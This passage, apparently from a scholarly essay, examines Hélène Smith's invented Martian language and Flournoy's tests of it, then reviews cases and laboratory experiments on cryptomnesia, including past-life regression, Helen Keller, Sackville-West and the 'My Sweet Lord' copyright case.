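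The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov later used this suggestion to attack Saussure. According to Cooper, Todorov argued in *Theories of the Symbol* (1977) that the letter stood for French as an image in a dream stands for an idea, and that Saussure missed this because he thought of all meaning as a system of signs like language. Todorov also accused Saussure of repression, claiming that Saussure found it easier to entertain the supernatural than to recognise a symbol. Several later writers repeated the charge.

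The criticism of Saussure is unfair. He left one detail unexplained, but he had said plainly that the speech was not Sanskrit and had explained it as a product of memory and invention. Cooper also shows how easily one can produce symbols of this kind. The French name for India, *Indes*, begins with a nasal vowel close to *a*, so the many *a*'s might express a wish to say *Indes*.

The Martian texts offer a way to test Henry's idea. Leaving out the proper name *Fédié*, *f* occurs in seven different words:

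| Martian word | Meaning | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| *finaïmé* | scents | 1 |
| *forimé* | marks | 1 |
| *fimès* | die | 1 |
| *furimir* | will love | 1 |
| *éfi* | things | 1 |
| *fouminé* | powerful | 3 |
| *firêzi* | certainly | 1 |

That makes nine *f*'s in about 940 words. The French translations of the same texts have 39, in words such as *fils* ("son"), *enfant* ("child") and *fidèle* ("faithful"), so Henry was right that Martian has unusually few. He dismissed the exceptions as slips of attention, which might explain a word that occurs once. But Smith used *fouminé* in September, October and December 1898, always to mean "powerful", so she had three months to replace it if she was trying to keep *f* out of the language.

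The consonant *j* is a bigger problem for Henry's explanation. The French translations contain nearly fifty examples of its sound, in words such as *je* ("I"), *jour* ("day") and *langage* ("language"), and the Martian texts have none. Smith avoided *j* more thoroughly than *f*, although *français* does not begin with *j*. The absence of any letter could be explained by finding a typically French word that contains it, so it doesn't help to reply that *je* is even more typically French. Smith's Martian differed from French in many of its proportions, so the shortage of *f* may need no special explanation.

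Others looked for a physical explanation. Fred Conybeare, reviewing Henry's book in 1903, wondered whether trance paralysed some of the muscles in Smith's lips. Cooper thinks *f* is harder to say than most sounds and *a* easier, and he points out that Goodman's recordings of speaking in tongues contain many *a*'s and no *f*. But *v* requires the same position of the lower lip and upper teeth as *f*, and Smith used it constantly, as in *Sivrouka*, *tava* and *vasanta*. Cooper also describes Martian as full of *a*, but by Flournoy's count *a* was hardly more common in Martian than in French. Ease of pronunciation cannot explain why she favoured *a* in the Sanskrit-like speech and *i* and *é* in Martian.

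The absence of *f* from the Indian speech may need little explanation because the sample is so small. Flournoy printed roughly seventy different words of it. About twenty are more or less real Sanskrit and could not have contained an *f*, which leaves about fifty invented words. If Smith had used *f* as rarely as in her Martian vocabulary, in about seven words out of 300, there would be a 30% chance of finding none in fifty. At the higher rate found in the French translations, the chance would be about 12%. These figures are rough, since invented words are not independent draws, but they are far from Saussure's hundred to one. Martian itself has a longer gap, with no *f* in the roughly 300 words of ten consecutive texts from June 1897 to February 1898.

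Smith's way of imitating Sanskrit would have made an *f* even less likely. Saussure thought she had picked up her *a*'s from the few real words she knew, and the same explanation works for the absence of *f*. Someone who makes new words from the sounds of *mama*, *priya* and *Ganapati* will leave out *f* without noticing that Sanskrit lacks it. No one can be sure that Smith always left it out, however, because the sitters did not write down most of what she said.

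## How the stories grew, and what changed when Flournoy objected

The séance notes on Mars often show what people had said in front of Smith before something new appeared in her visions. People were already discussing life on Mars before she had any visions of it. Camille Flammarion, a French astronomer who wrote popular books, had ended his work on Mars by suggesting that Martians and humans might one day communicate. Flournoy found no sign that Smith had read it, but she knew Flammarion's name and some of his ideas. Spiritists liked him because he seemed to give scientific support to their belief in rebirth on other planets. In 1892 one of her circles talked more than once about whether Mars was inhabited.

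### Lemaître's wish

For two years nothing came of this talk. On 28 October 1894 Smith held her first séance at Lemaître's house. One of the guests, whom Flournoy called Mme Mirbel, was a widow with a serious eye disease. Her only son, Alexis, who had been Lemaître's pupil, had died. Smith described a young man whom the sitters easily recognised as Alexis, and an old man named Raspail, who prescribed a treatment for the widow's eyes, but no one mentioned Mars.

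At the second séance there, on 25 November, Smith saw a bright light high above her and felt herself floating through fog that turned from blue to pink, grey and black. Before anyone knew where she was going, the table rapped out "Lemaître, that which you have so long desired!" She then found herself on Mars, among houses with fountains on their roofs. Lemaître did not understand the message until M. S., who regularly attended Smith's séances, reminded him of having said that it would be very interesting to know what was happening on other planets. Cifali dates that conversation to the summer of 1893. Flournoy had little doubt that Smith had heard of the remark through M. S., which is likely, though nobody recorded him repeating it to her.

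Mme Mirbel was there again, so Alexis and Raspail came back. They were now on Mars, where Raspail was addressing an audience in a large hall, with Alexis in the front row. Through the table, Alexis scolded his mother for neglecting the treatment. Flournoy pointed out that the hall had nothing Martian about it and that this family conversation didn't need to be set on another planet. Smith had one subject for Lemaître and another for Mme Mirbel, and she seems to have combined the two subjects because both people were in the room.

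Such a mixture would have no consequences in a dream, but people at the séance took it seriously, so the later visions had to make sense of it. When Alexis next appeared on Mars, in February 1896, he had been reborn there and had forgotten his French. He claimed to be five or six years old, though Smith thought him remarkably big for his age. By November he had died there as well and become Esenale, the translator. In September 1897 Leopold explained, without being asked, why Alexis had been able to speak French to his mother at one séance and not later. Leopold said that Alexis had died two days before that séance, and that a soul that has just left its body can remember an earlier life. Flournoy called this theory awkward but doubted that Leopold could have found a better one.

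### Fifteen months without Mars

Mars then disappeared from the séances for fifteen months. The Indian story, in which Flournoy had a leading role, took up most of 1895. Flournoy also thought the Martian language needed incubation, meaning hidden mental work between a suggestion and its result. Cifali suggests that Smith turned to Martian because scholars had begun to doubt her Sanskrit and she needed a new marvel. This theory fits the dates poorly, since Saussure became involved only in May 1896, three months after the first Martian words. Other scholars may have had doubts earlier, though.

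On 2 February 1896 an imaginary woman invited Smith into a small car, first in French and then in something that sounded like Chinese. Leopold announced that this was the language of Mars and that Smith would speak it. Cifali prints Smith's half of the conversation from Lemaître's notes. Smith complained that she disliked learning foreign languages, asked whether this one was Chinese, and begged the woman to speak French. Then she began to speak Martian, very fast. She also demonstrated Martian manners, which involved clapping, tapping the nose and chin, and gliding on the floor.

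Flournoy thought Smith made her first real Martian words later that evening, in her answers to Lemaître. If she had already had a whole language, he reasoned, some phrases would have turned up in her daily life, as they often did later. None did for more than seven months. He supposed that she spent that time building a vocabulary with fixed meanings, because the sitters wanted fixed meanings.

For most of those months Smith was ill and held no regular séances. Cifali believes that Lemaître wrote an article about Smith during this break. He mentioned in it that children sometimes make up a language for fun. Cifali is certain that Smith read this soon after he wrote it and set out to refute it by producing a language that could be translated word for word. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence that Smith saw the article, which wasn't published until the spring of 1897.

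The visions returned on 5 September 1896, when Smith got up at a quarter past three in the morning to rescue some flowers from the wind, then sat on her bed and watched Astané fly over a lake. Later that month she wrote down the sentence about his house. After waiting nearly a month for a translation, Flournoy tried what he called a disguised suggestion. He wrote to Leopold, care of Smith, asking what the sentence meant. Two days after the letter arrived, her hand produced eighteen lines of verse containing the instructions for calling Esenale. The sitters followed these instructions for the next two and a half years.

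### Pens for the fingertip

The Martian alphabet appeared eighteen months after Smith first hinted at it. On 16 February 1896 she laughed at the pencil a sitter was using to take notes and said that one didn't write like that. When Lemaître gave her a pen dipped in ink, she wiped the ink off with her fingertip and made blots on the paper. The sitters insisted she write, but she said everything had been taken away from her. In November she predicted that Astané would teach her, and in May 1897 Astané promised that she would soon be able to write.

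On 20 June 1897 Smith asked an invisible Martian for a large ring that ended in a point and could be used for writing. One of the sitters, M. R., had with him some small pocket pens that fitted on the end of the index finger like this. Three days later Flournoy offered her two of them. She tried one, threw it away and took a pencil, saying that ordinary means would do. On 3 August, at work, she saw strange characters floating around her, and on the 22nd she copied her first Martian words, again with a pencil. Similar devices still appeared in her visions of Mars. In October 1898 she saw a Martian girl writing with a point on her fingertip, and in March 1899 she saw a man with a sort of nail attached to his finger.

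Mars also appeared in her work at the shop. Cifali reports that in October 1897 Smith kept writing the month on the dockets as 3 instead of 10. The third month, March, is *mars* in French.

### A planet made of earthly things

Flournoy thought much of Smith's Mars came from the East, or from a European's idea of it. Astané had a yellow complexion, long hair and an embroidered robe. The women wore butterflies in their hair, and the houses resembled pagodas, kiosks and minarets. In November 1896 Smith saw Astané in a costume that looked more oriental than Martian and asked where she had seen it before. The answer, given through the table, was "In India". When the sitters asked more questions, they were told that Astané had been Kanga, a fakir devoted to Simandini. Flournoy suspected that the Indian and Martian stories had both grown from pictures or descriptions of hot countries Smith had come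 across when she was young.

The machines were more like those on Earth. Martians travelled in a *miza*, a little house that rolled on balls, swayed with a ticking noise and then glided off like a train. Coloured globes lit the streets, and one bridge sank into the water to let boats pass instead of rising. In a nursery, babies drank through tubes from deer-like animals. Smith had usually changed one detail of something familiar, as people tend to do when psychologists ask them to invent creatures from another planet.

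Unlike the names from De Marlès, these resemblances do not identify a particular source. Smith seems to have taken from popular astronomy only the idea that Mars had inhabitants and that someone might reach them.

### Arguing with Leopold and with Smith

By 1898 Flournoy was sure that Martian was disguised French, and he admitted that he was growing tired of it. New texts arrived slowly and differed little from the old ones. He decided to attack the belief behind them to see what would happen.

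Flournoy first raised his objections with Leopold, on 13 February, while Smith was deeply asleep. His evidence included the French *ch* and the single Martian word for both meanings of the French *le*. Leopold followed the argument but replied that there were more extraordinary things than that. Flournoy could find no effect on the later texts.

On 6 October Flournoy visited Smith and raised some general objections while she was awake. She answered that if the visions came from Mars, the language must too, however much it resembled French. She thought the visions could be real, because spirits could communicate with each other and mediums could see and hear at any distance. She did not insist that the messages came from Mars, provided he accepted that they came from somewhere outside her. Her own mind couldn't be producing them, she said, because she had never had the slightest feeling of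 doing so.

Ten days later, after a séance at his house, Flournoy went through the evidence with Smith for more than an hour. He pointed out the many *i*'s and *e*'s, the French word order, and the meaningless *m* that imitated the *t* of *reviendra-t-il*. He said that a planet with a different year and different gravity should have people, plants and houses of different proportions. He added that Mars presumably had many languages, so it was odd that Esenale spoke one so close to French. He also said that the scenery looked oriental, and Smith agreed that she had always been fond of oriental things.

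She listened with great interest and sometimes seemed disconcerted, but she had an answer to everything. She argued that science was not infallible and that no scientist had been to Mars, so nobody could say her visions were wrong. She did not see why Flournoy preferred the idea, absurd to her, of a hidden self playing tricks on her. Flournoy conceded that only a voyage to Mars could settle the matter completely, and they parted on good terms.

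Her answers were reasonable for someone who trusted her own experience. But her mind could have been active without her feeling it, just as people often remember a name without any sense of having searched for it. She could also have defended any other description of Mars equally well by appealing to the limits of science.

### The dwarfs

Six days later Smith heard a Martian sentence in which *bindié idé* translated *trouve-t-on* ("does one find"), this time without an extra consonant to match the French *t*. Flournoy thought the change might be the first result of his criticism, but the extra consonant had appeared only once before, so its absence means little. On 27 October a new Martian, the astronomer Ramié, wrote through her hand and promised revelations.

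On 2 November, seventeen days after the long conversation, Smith was getting ready to sew at a quarter past six in the morning when her lamp seemed to go out and an arm gripped her waist. It was Ramié, who showed her a country with no trees or grass. The inhabitants were at most three feet tall, with huge hands, black nails, noses like beans, and heads about three inches high and six inches wide. They lived in long, low cabins without windows or doors, each with a tunnel into the ground. Smith would almost have taken them for animals if one of them had not spoken. She wrote down the words, which nobody could translate until 18 December, when Astané repeated them through her and gave the Martian for each. Esenale then translated the Martian into French. Flournoy called the new language ultra-Martian.

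| Ultra-Martian | Martian | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| bak | sirima | rameau | branch |
| sanak | nêbé | vert | green |
| top | viniâ ti mis métiche | nom d'un homme | name of a man |
| anok | ivré | sacré | sacred |
| sik | toué | dans | in |
| étip | viniâ ti misé bigâ | nom d'une enfant | name of a girl |
| vané | azâni | mal | badly, or harm |
| sanim | maprinié | entré | entered |
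| batam | imizi | sous | under |
| issem | kramâ | panier | basket |
| tanak | ziné | bleu | blue |
| vanem | viniâ ti mis zaki | nom d'un animal | name of an animal |
| sébim | datrinié | caché | hidden |
| mazak | tuzé | malade | ill |
| tatak | vâmé | triste | sad |
| sakam | gâmié | pleure | weeps |

Flournoy could not work out what the sentence meant. He suggested that perhaps the little girl Étip was weeping because a man called Top had harmed the sacred animal Vanem, which was lying ill under some green branches. But he noticed that the vision had contained no green branches.

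He matched the new world to his criticisms:

| Flournoy's objection | What appeared on 2 November |
|---|---|
| People and houses had earthly proportions | Dwarfs with heads twice as wide as they were high, and houses to match |
| The scenery was a colourful copy of the Orient | Bare ground and plain cabins |
| Mars should have more than one language | A second language |
| Martian had too many *i*'s and *e*'s | Seventeen *a*'s, against ten *i*'s and *e*'s |
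| The word order was French | Very little order of any kind |
| The *ch* was French | No *ch* |

The vowels are a much more impressive match than the absence of *ch*. About one Martian word in fourteen contains *ch*, so a list of sixteen words would have none about three times in ten by chance. The letter *a* makes up 59% of the vowels, compared with 16% in ordinary Martian. However, Smith did not have to invent a new sound, since her "Hindoo" was already full of *a*'s. Ramié's message of 27 October contained a word, *vadâzâ*, that Flournoy thought Smith had borrowed from the Indian story.

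Flournoy thought the words were disordered because Smith had accepted his point about French word order but had no idea what other order to use. Alternatively, the sixteen words may have meant nothing on 2 November, and she may have given each of them a meaning in December without trying to form a sentence. The return of the same words in later texts ruled this out for ordinary Martian, but Flournoy's book contains no second ultra-Martian text to check.

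### What she left unchanged

Some French word order survived even in this text. "Branch green" and "basket blue" put the colour after the noun, as French does, and "entered under basket blue" would be normal French with an article added. Every sound in the text exists in French. Smith was still replacing words one by one. Apart from the three names, each word has exactly one equivalent in Martian and one in French, whereas real languages divide up meanings differently.

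This suggests that the inventor could change a feature once somebody had named it but did not understand the principle behind the complaint. Flournoy had mentioned gravity, for example, but Smith seems to have understood only that sizes should be different. Leopold said that the dwarfs lived on one of the smaller planets, where weak gravity would, if anything, have allowed people to grow tall.

Flournoy does not mention asking for a few of the changes. Fifteen of the sixteen words end in a consonant, which is rare in Martian, and the articles are gone. The new endings may simply result from avoiding *é* and *i*, the most common Martian endings, and leaving out articles is an easy way to make a sentence look less French. But his summary covers a conversation of over an hour in about a page, so nobody can be sure that he didn't ask for these changes too. The summary doesn't specifically mention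 *ch*, for example, although he later listed it among his October objections.

Ordinary Martian did not change. The texts of 1899 still follow French word order and are full of *i*'s and *é*'s. Flournoy thought that correcting the language would have meant contradicting everything the Martians had already said, whereas inventing a new world could meet his objections without admitting that the old one was wrong.

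### A test without a control

This was a poor experiment, with one subject, one trial and no control. Smith had produced new things before without any objections from Flournoy, including the first Martian words and the alphabet, so another novelty in the autumn of 1898 would not have been surprising. Flournoy recorded no prediction before 2 November, and he judged the matches himself, having long believed that suggestion explained the whole story. The attempt with Leopold cannot serve as a control, because it differed from the October conversation in length and content as well as in the listener.

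Incubation made it even easier to count a suggestion as successful. It could last seventeen days, as with the dwarfs, or eighteen months, as with the alphabet. If a suggestion can take effect at any time, almost any new development will follow some suggestion.

Flournoy could have tested Smith more carefully. He could have written down a dozen criticisms and told her only six, chosen at random. Somebody who did not know which six she had heard could then have compared her next visions with all twelve. He could also have made a false complaint, for example that Martian contained too many *a*'s, to see whether the letter became rarer.

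The result is still hard to dismiss as chance, because the vowels changed a lot and the introduction of the dwarfs met several objections at once, all within three weeks. A spiritist could reply that Ramié had also heard the objections and chosen a world that would meet them, but that would explain only the timing, not why the dwarfs' language had only French sounds and matched French word for word. The experiment does not show that the work was unconscious. Seventeen days is more than enough time to make up sixteen words on purpose, and Smith's good faith is the only evidence that she didn't.

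Cifali argues that the sitters created Martian as much as Smith did, and that Flournoy took no account of his own suggestions. The records support much of this. On 21 February 1897, for instance, he had Smith kneel, beat time with her eyelids and prick her finger on an imaginary rose. But the claim that he ignored his own influence is unfair to his chapter on ultra-Martian, where his whole argument depends on the effect of his remarks. Rosenberg calls the medium and her investigators "uneasy collaborators", which fits the story of the dwarfs better, because Flournoy supplied the complaints but never asked for a second world or for the dwarfs in it.

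### Uranus and the moon

Flournoy ended his account by correctly predicting that Smith would produce more of the new language, and perhaps several others. Rosenberg relates that Flournoy's follow-up study of 1901 described further stories set on Uranus, the moon and elsewhere, each with a new language and writing system. Flournoy had to rely on other people's reports of these stories. His prediction was also not a reliable test, because it may have influenced Smith, who knew his book about her well enough to dispute it.

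The same difficulty affects the script that the ultra-Martians eventually acquired. According to Rosenberg, its signs stood for ideas rather than sounds. A sample printed with his article is captioned as Martian but appears to be in this script. It has single signs for "dog breeder", "hole digger" and "bearer of sacred water". Smith knew by then that Flournoy considered the Martian alphabet an imitation of the French one, a criticism that could not be made of the new signs.

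## Other cases of forgotten reading, confirmed and disputed

Flournoy never found anyone who had seen Hélène Smith reading De Marlès. Investigators of several other cases did find evidence that people had read the source material, but they rarely had more than those people's word that they had forgotten it.

*Cryptomnesia and Parapsychology* (Stevenson, 1983) reviewed most of the known cases. Ian Stevenson, a psychiatrist who collected children's claims to remember past lives, believed that some people learn about the past by paranormal means, so he had a motive to be hard on ordinary explanations. He agreed that anyone who presents a case as paranormal must first rule out normal sources, but he complained that sceptics often found a book containing the right facts and never asked whether the person had read it. He argued that anyone who asserts cryptomnesia, rather than suspending judgement,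 must show that the source matches in detail and that the person definitely or probably came across it. He also held that the explanation must account for the whole case.

### A medieval lady and a medieval song

The Blanche Poynings case passes these tests better than any other séance case. G. Lowes Dickinson described it in 1911 for the Society for Psychical Research. Under hypnosis, a young woman produced messages from a medieval lady called Blanche Poynings, with at least 23 proper names, most of them belonging to obscure people. The facts were in *Countess Maud*, a historical novel by Emily Holt, and the woman admitted she had seen the book. Stevenson thought this removed all doubt about the source. She had almost certainly read it only once, as a child. Dickinson did not give her age, so Stevenson could only guess that she had read it more than a dozen years earlier.

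Her admission is stronger evidence than Smith's denial, because she had no obvious reason to invent it and it undermined the ghost story. It establishes that she had read the source, but we still have only her word that she had forgotten its contents.

The Finnish psychiatrist Reima Kampman looked for such sources systematically. Harris (1990) explains in *Many Happy Returns* that Kampman recruited volunteers from the top three grades of Oulu's secondary schools, selected those who could enter deep hypnosis, and told them to go back to a time before their birth when they were somebody else. One girl of twelve or thirteen produced eight past lives. As Dorothy, an innkeeper's daughter in thirteenth-century England, she sang, in old-fashioned English, a song that none of the listeners knew.

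Seven years later Kampman hypnotized her again and asked where the song came from. She remembered taking a book from a library shelf at thirteen and flicking through it, and she could say where in the book the song was. The book was a Finnish translation of a history of music by Benjamin Britten and Imogen Holst, and the song was "Sumer is icumen in". Stevenson got a copy of the Finnish page and found eighteen English words of the song on it.

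This is impressive, but the girl could have come across the book in the seven years after she first sang the song, and only her memory under hypnosis puts it earlier. The song is also famous enough that she could have learned it some other way. Stevenson noticed that Kampman's two reports give somewhat different ages for her, and that the first report on Dorothy does not mention the song, which is odd because it was the most striking thing she did. Harris writes of "a spate of similar successes" but gives no number. Stevenson wanted to know how many such searches had failed, and he knew of at least one.

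In the 1950s Edwin Zolik of Marquette University also hypnotized people into past lives and then asked them for the sources. Harris counts his work as a success. Stevenson read the two cases that Zolik published in detail and found that the stories did not closely match their supposed sources, and that Zolik had not checked those sources. People who invent a past life to oblige a hypnotist may invent a source for the same reason, though Kampman's subject named a book that other people could check.

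### Writers who were wide awake

Helen Keller, deaf and blind since infancy, was still a child when she published "The Frost King" in 1892. Readers soon noticed that it closely resembled "The Frost Fairies", a story Margaret Canby published before Keller was born. Neither Keller nor her teacher, Anne Sullivan, could remember it. Sullivan eventually traced a copy of Canby's book to a friend Keller had stayed with about four years earlier. The friend did not remember the story either, but felt sure she had read to Keller from the book by spelling the words into her hand. Stevenson thought Keller could have encountered the story only once.

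Sullivan found a copy in a house where Keller had stayed at a known time. Flournoy had looked for similar evidence in his own case but found none. Sullivan's task was easier because few people could read to Keller, so there were few people to ask.

In 1905 Carl Jung compared a passage of Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* with a much older tale in a collection edited by Justinus Kerner. In both, sailors go ashore on a volcanic island to shoot rabbits and see someone flying through the air. Two writers might independently think of a flying man near a volcano, but they are unlikely to both include the rabbits. Nietzsche's sister told Jung that her brother had read Kerner when he was between about twelve and fifteen, roughly 26 years before he wrote the passage. Her testimony is weaker evidence than Sullivan's because she was recalling something from decades before, and scholars later found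 that she had falsified Nietzsche's letters. Nietzsche had died in 1900, so no one could ask him whether he had forgotten the tale or used it on purpose.

The best proof that a writer had read the forgotten source comes from the case of the English poet Vita Sackville-West. In 1949 she published "The Novice and Her Lover", then noticed that it was almost identical to a poem by Clifford Dyment. Dyment's first version, from 1943, had 100 words, and 88 of them appeared in hers in nearly the same order. She did not remember seeing his poem, but Dyment had a letter from her, dated 8 November 1944, praising it.

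Even so, she may not have held the poem in memory. Two people who studied the case suggested that she had copied it out because she liked it, left off Dyment's name, and years later found it in her own handwriting. In that case, she would have forgotten the poem's source, but the words would have survived on paper. Stevenson was inclined to think she would have remembered copying it. She found no such copy, and she could not remember composing the poem.

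### A hit song in court

In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Owen had to decide whether George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Both songs repeat one short phrase (*sol-mi-re*) four times and then move to another (*sol-la-do-la-do*), which comes four times in the older song and three times in Harrison's. Both also add a grace note, a small extra note, the second time the second phrase is sung. Harrison's expert witness agreed that he had never seen the two phrases in this order anywhere else.

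Harrison could hardly have missed the song, which was number one in the United States for five weeks and was twelfth in England on 1 June 1963, when a Beatles song was first. Owen believed that Harrison had not copied deliberately. He supposed that Harrison tried various combinations of notes and kept one that felt right because some part of his mind knew it had worked before. Owen ruled that this was still infringement, "even though subconsciously accomplished", and cited decisions of 1936 and 1965. An appeals court upheld the ruling, and another later applied the same principle to the singer Michael Bolton. In American law, a songwriter who had access to a song and produced something too similar is liable whether or not he knew he was copying.

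The ruling is less useful as evidence about memory. Harrison worked out the song with other musicians, including Billy Preston, who made the first recording. Owen conceded that Preston might have supplied both the second phrase and the grace note, which Harrison dropped when he recorded the song himself. This did not matter legally, but it leaves open whose memory the copied material came from. Harrison would have been liable whether or not the copying was unconscious, so the court had no need to test that question.

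Cronin, in a commentary on the case, thinks Owen made too much of the grace note by treating it like a copied mistake. He also points out that the harmonies are not identical, although Owen said they were, and that the chords the songs share are among the most common in Western music. He considers the finding of unconscious copying speculative.

### Copied mistakes

A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared grace note, which a songwriter may just like. Stevenson mentions a hypnotized woman who seemed to relive a witchcraft trial at Chelmsford and dated it to 1556, ten years too early. A nineteenth-century reprint of a pamphlet about the trial has the same wrong date.

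Jane Evans was a Welsh housewife whose accounts of past lives, recorded by the hypnotherapist Arnall Bloxham, impressed television viewers in the 1970s. As the servant of Jacques Coeur, a rich merchant in fifteenth-century France, she knew about his house, his clothes and his intrigues at court, but not that he had a wife and five children. Harris found the likely reason in *The Moneyman*, a 1947 novel about Coeur whose author, Costain, explained in his introduction that he had left out the family because they got in the way of the story. Harris also traced Evans's life in Roman Britain to a novel by Louis De Wohl. But Evans said she had never heard of Coeur, and she refused to help with any investigation. Harris's textual evidence is at least as good as Flournoy's for De Marlès, but he had no more proof than Flournoy did that his subject had read the book.

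Arguments from mistakes can also go wrong. On 1 September 1874 the English medium Stainton Moses received a message from Abraham Florentine, a veteran of the War of 1812 who had just died in Brooklyn. Florentine's widow gave a different age for him than the message did. In 1921 a researcher found obituaries in two New York newspapers, printed almost four weeks before the séance, that gave the same age as the message. This suggested that Moses had repeated the newspapers' mistake, until Stevenson checked the death certificate, had someone look up the burial record, and discovered that the widow was wrong and the newspapers and the message were right. Moses may still have read an obituary, since the message contained nothing that the obituaries did not, but nobody has shown that he did.

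In a case that G. Zorab reported in 1940, a man who had died in an accident supposedly spoke at a séance. Before the séance, a newspaper had described his death, but it got several details wrong that the message got right, so the report could not have been the medium's only source.

A copied mistake does not show whether a medium forgot the source or committed fraud. An English medium in Philadelphia repeated a Bristol newspaper's misspelling of a dead man's surname. Stevenson knew that others had implicated this medium in fraudulent séances, and he concluded that the message was a fraud too. The same misspelling from a more reputable medium might have passed as cryptomnesia.

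### Forgotten, or only denied?

Michael Heap, a psychologist who does not believe in past lives, doubts that the forgetting is usually real. In *Memory, fantasy and past lives*, Heap (1990) finds it unlikely that Evans could have forgotten the source of so much material from several novels. A hypnotist who asks for a past life is also asking the subject not to know where the details come from, because details she admits to having read would not count as memories of a past life. She may therefore deny knowledge that she has. Heap predicts that if hypnotists told people to use everything they remembered from lessons, films and books, the performances would be just as vivid and much of the forgetting would disappear. This would be a good test of his view, but he offers only the prediction.

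Some past-life identities may come from the hypnotist's prompting rather than a forgotten book. *Creating Past-Life Identity in Hypnotic Regression* describes two experiments made for Korean television, one using a real historical person and the other an invented character. The experimenters mentioned the chosen identity three times while counting the subjects back to a past life, and five of the six subjects then became that person. However, Scientific American's *Maybe You Have a Bad Memory* reports that Maarten Peters of Maastricht University tested patients of reincarnation therapists and found that those with past-life memories were more likely than other people to misremember where information came from. It is therefore plausible that such people really do confuse their sources, even if some of them are also playing along.

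The danger that cryptomnesia can explain anything, already clear with De Marlès, arises with every supposed past life. Anyone who confirms a fact from such a life must find it recorded or remembered somewhere, and a sceptic can then propose that record or memory as the forgotten source. This did little to settle the argument over Bridey Murphy, the nineteenth-century Irishwoman whom the American Virginia Tighe described under hypnosis in 1952. According to the *Skeptic's Dictionary* entry on cryptomnesia, Tighe was most likely recalling forgotten events from her own life, if she was not cheating. Stevenson thought cryptomnesia was almost certainly the wrong explanation. He argued that the correct details in such cases come from so many sources, some known only to scholars, that it is easier to imagine someone researching them in secret than reading so widely and forgetting all of it.

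Stevenson did not always insist on proof of exposure. In *An Analysis of Some Suspect Drop-in Communications*, Stevenson and Beloff (1980) studied Margo Williams, a medium who had written messages from at least 60 spirits in less than two years. They found all the checkable details of one message within eight lines of a book in a library she regularly used. A second book there contained the same mistake as another of her messages. They had no evidence that she had read either book, but concluded that the information had reached her in some normal way. For the same reason, Stevenson thought Smith had probably seen De Marlès somewhere. These exceptions are sensible because a close enough match can make up for missing proof of exposure.

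### What a sound report needs

One way to test whether cryptomnesia explains a case is to work out in advance which facts the person should not know if it does. Venn (1988), in *Hypnosis and Reincarnation*, did this with Matthew, an optometrist's assistant from Oklahoma who under hypnosis became Jacques Trecaulte, a French pilot shot down in August 1914. Over 60 sessions, Matthew made 47 statements that Venn could check. Thirty concerned matters covered by popular books or the public libraries within Venn's reach, such as French towns and weapons manufacturers. The other 17, which included the names of relatives and a street in Jacques's home town, could be checked only in France. A real pilot should have known his own family and street at least as well as the names of arms firms, while someone drawing on half-remembered books and television should have got the details checked in French archives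 wrong.

Sixteen of the 30 statements were true, and none of the 17 were. This is strong evidence against a past life but weaker evidence for cryptomnesia, because Venn never identified a particular book or programme as the source, and general knowledge combined with invention would give the same result.

Venn recommended recording many sessions, searching the archives thoroughly and reporting failures as well as successes. The Korean experiments are a reason to record the hypnotist's words too. An investigator should list every checkable statement before looking for a source, so that nobody can later select the ones that fit. If the argument depends on a copied mistake, somebody has to confirm that it is a mistake, as Stevenson did for Florentine's age. Evidence of exposure should be dated and not depend on the subject's memory. Sackville-West's letter meets this standard, and Kampman's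 library book would have met it if a loan record had survived.

Showing that the person forgot the reading takes separate evidence, which is the hardest to get. An investigator can at least make it easy for the person to admit having read something, as Heap suggested, and see whether they still deny it. It was never easy for Smith, because admitting that she had read De Marlès would have meant giving up Simandini.

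## Laboratory experiments on unconscious copying and structured invention

People who investigate mediums and songwriters rarely know for certain what the person had read or heard. In an experiment, psychologists can supply the source themselves and record who heard what. Volunteers asked to think of, say, uses for a brick also have less reason to lie about where their ideas came from than a medium who claims to have had a past life.

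### Taking turns

Brown and Murphy published the first experiment on unconscious copying in 1989. Groups of four students took turns giving examples of a category, such as birds. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples. Finally, each student had to think of new examples that nobody in the group had mentioned. The Marginalian (2014) quotes a summary of the results by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. In the recall task, 75% of the students claimed at least one of someone else's examples as their own, and 70% copied at least once when asked for new examples. They almost always copied other people rather than repeating themselves.

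These percentages count people rather than answers. Elliman (2009), in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, reports that students copied others more often than chance would predict in all three stages, and most often in the last, where the rate was 9%. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because someone who gives sixteen answers, with a 9% chance of copying each time, has an almost 80% chance of copying at least once.

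In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had volunteers take turns with a computer at finding words in letter puzzles. These volunteers copied substantially more than Brown and Murphy's had. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead studied people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Elliman relates that they also offered some participants money to avoid other people's ideas, but this did not help much. Of these participants, 75% claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, 92% offered at least one old idea as new, and none earned the reward.

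Heap suspects that people who relive past lives only pretend to have forgotten their sources. Some of them may be pretending, but people also make mistakes about their sources when they are offered a reward for avoiding them.

### Two people who both say "apple"

Many of these copies could be coincidences. Most people asked for a fruit soon think of an apple, even if no one has just said it. Brown and Murphy tested this by giving the final tasks to people who had skipped the first stage and so had heard no one else's examples. Many of their answers would still have counted as copying. The groups that did the first stage copied more than this, which is why later researchers describe the rates as above chance. But the raw figures exaggerate how much copying there was.

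In *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, Lange and Hollins (2017) compared people's memory with a computer simulation. They had pairs of people take turns making letters and other shapes with their bodies. The next day, each person tried to repeat either their own actions or their partner's. The simulation replaced their memories with guesses drawn from all the actions made in the experiment, with popular actions more likely to come up. Guessing alone produced about as many mistakes over whose action was whose as the real participants made, but it did not match their number of correct answers. When Lange and Hollins gave the simulated people some memory of their own actions, but none of their partner's, the results closely matched those of the real people who had tried to repeat their own.

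So a person can appear to copy a partner without remembering anything the partner did. The simulation did not work for people trying to repeat their partner's actions, and Lange and Hollins concluded that neither guessing nor the strength of a memory could explain all the results.

Brown and Murphy may also have encouraged guessing. Their students had to recall as many examples as they had originally given, so a student who remembered three out of four had to come up with a fourth. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016), Hollins, Lange and colleagues let people write down as many or as few answers as they liked, and the participants still made mistakes.

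Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that participants were exposed to a source, but often only weak evidence that they copied a particular answer from it, since the match could be a coincidence. In the Geneva case, coincidence is much less likely because nobody would guess the prince and fortress in De Marlès, but the evidence of exposure is weak.

### How people judge where an idea came from

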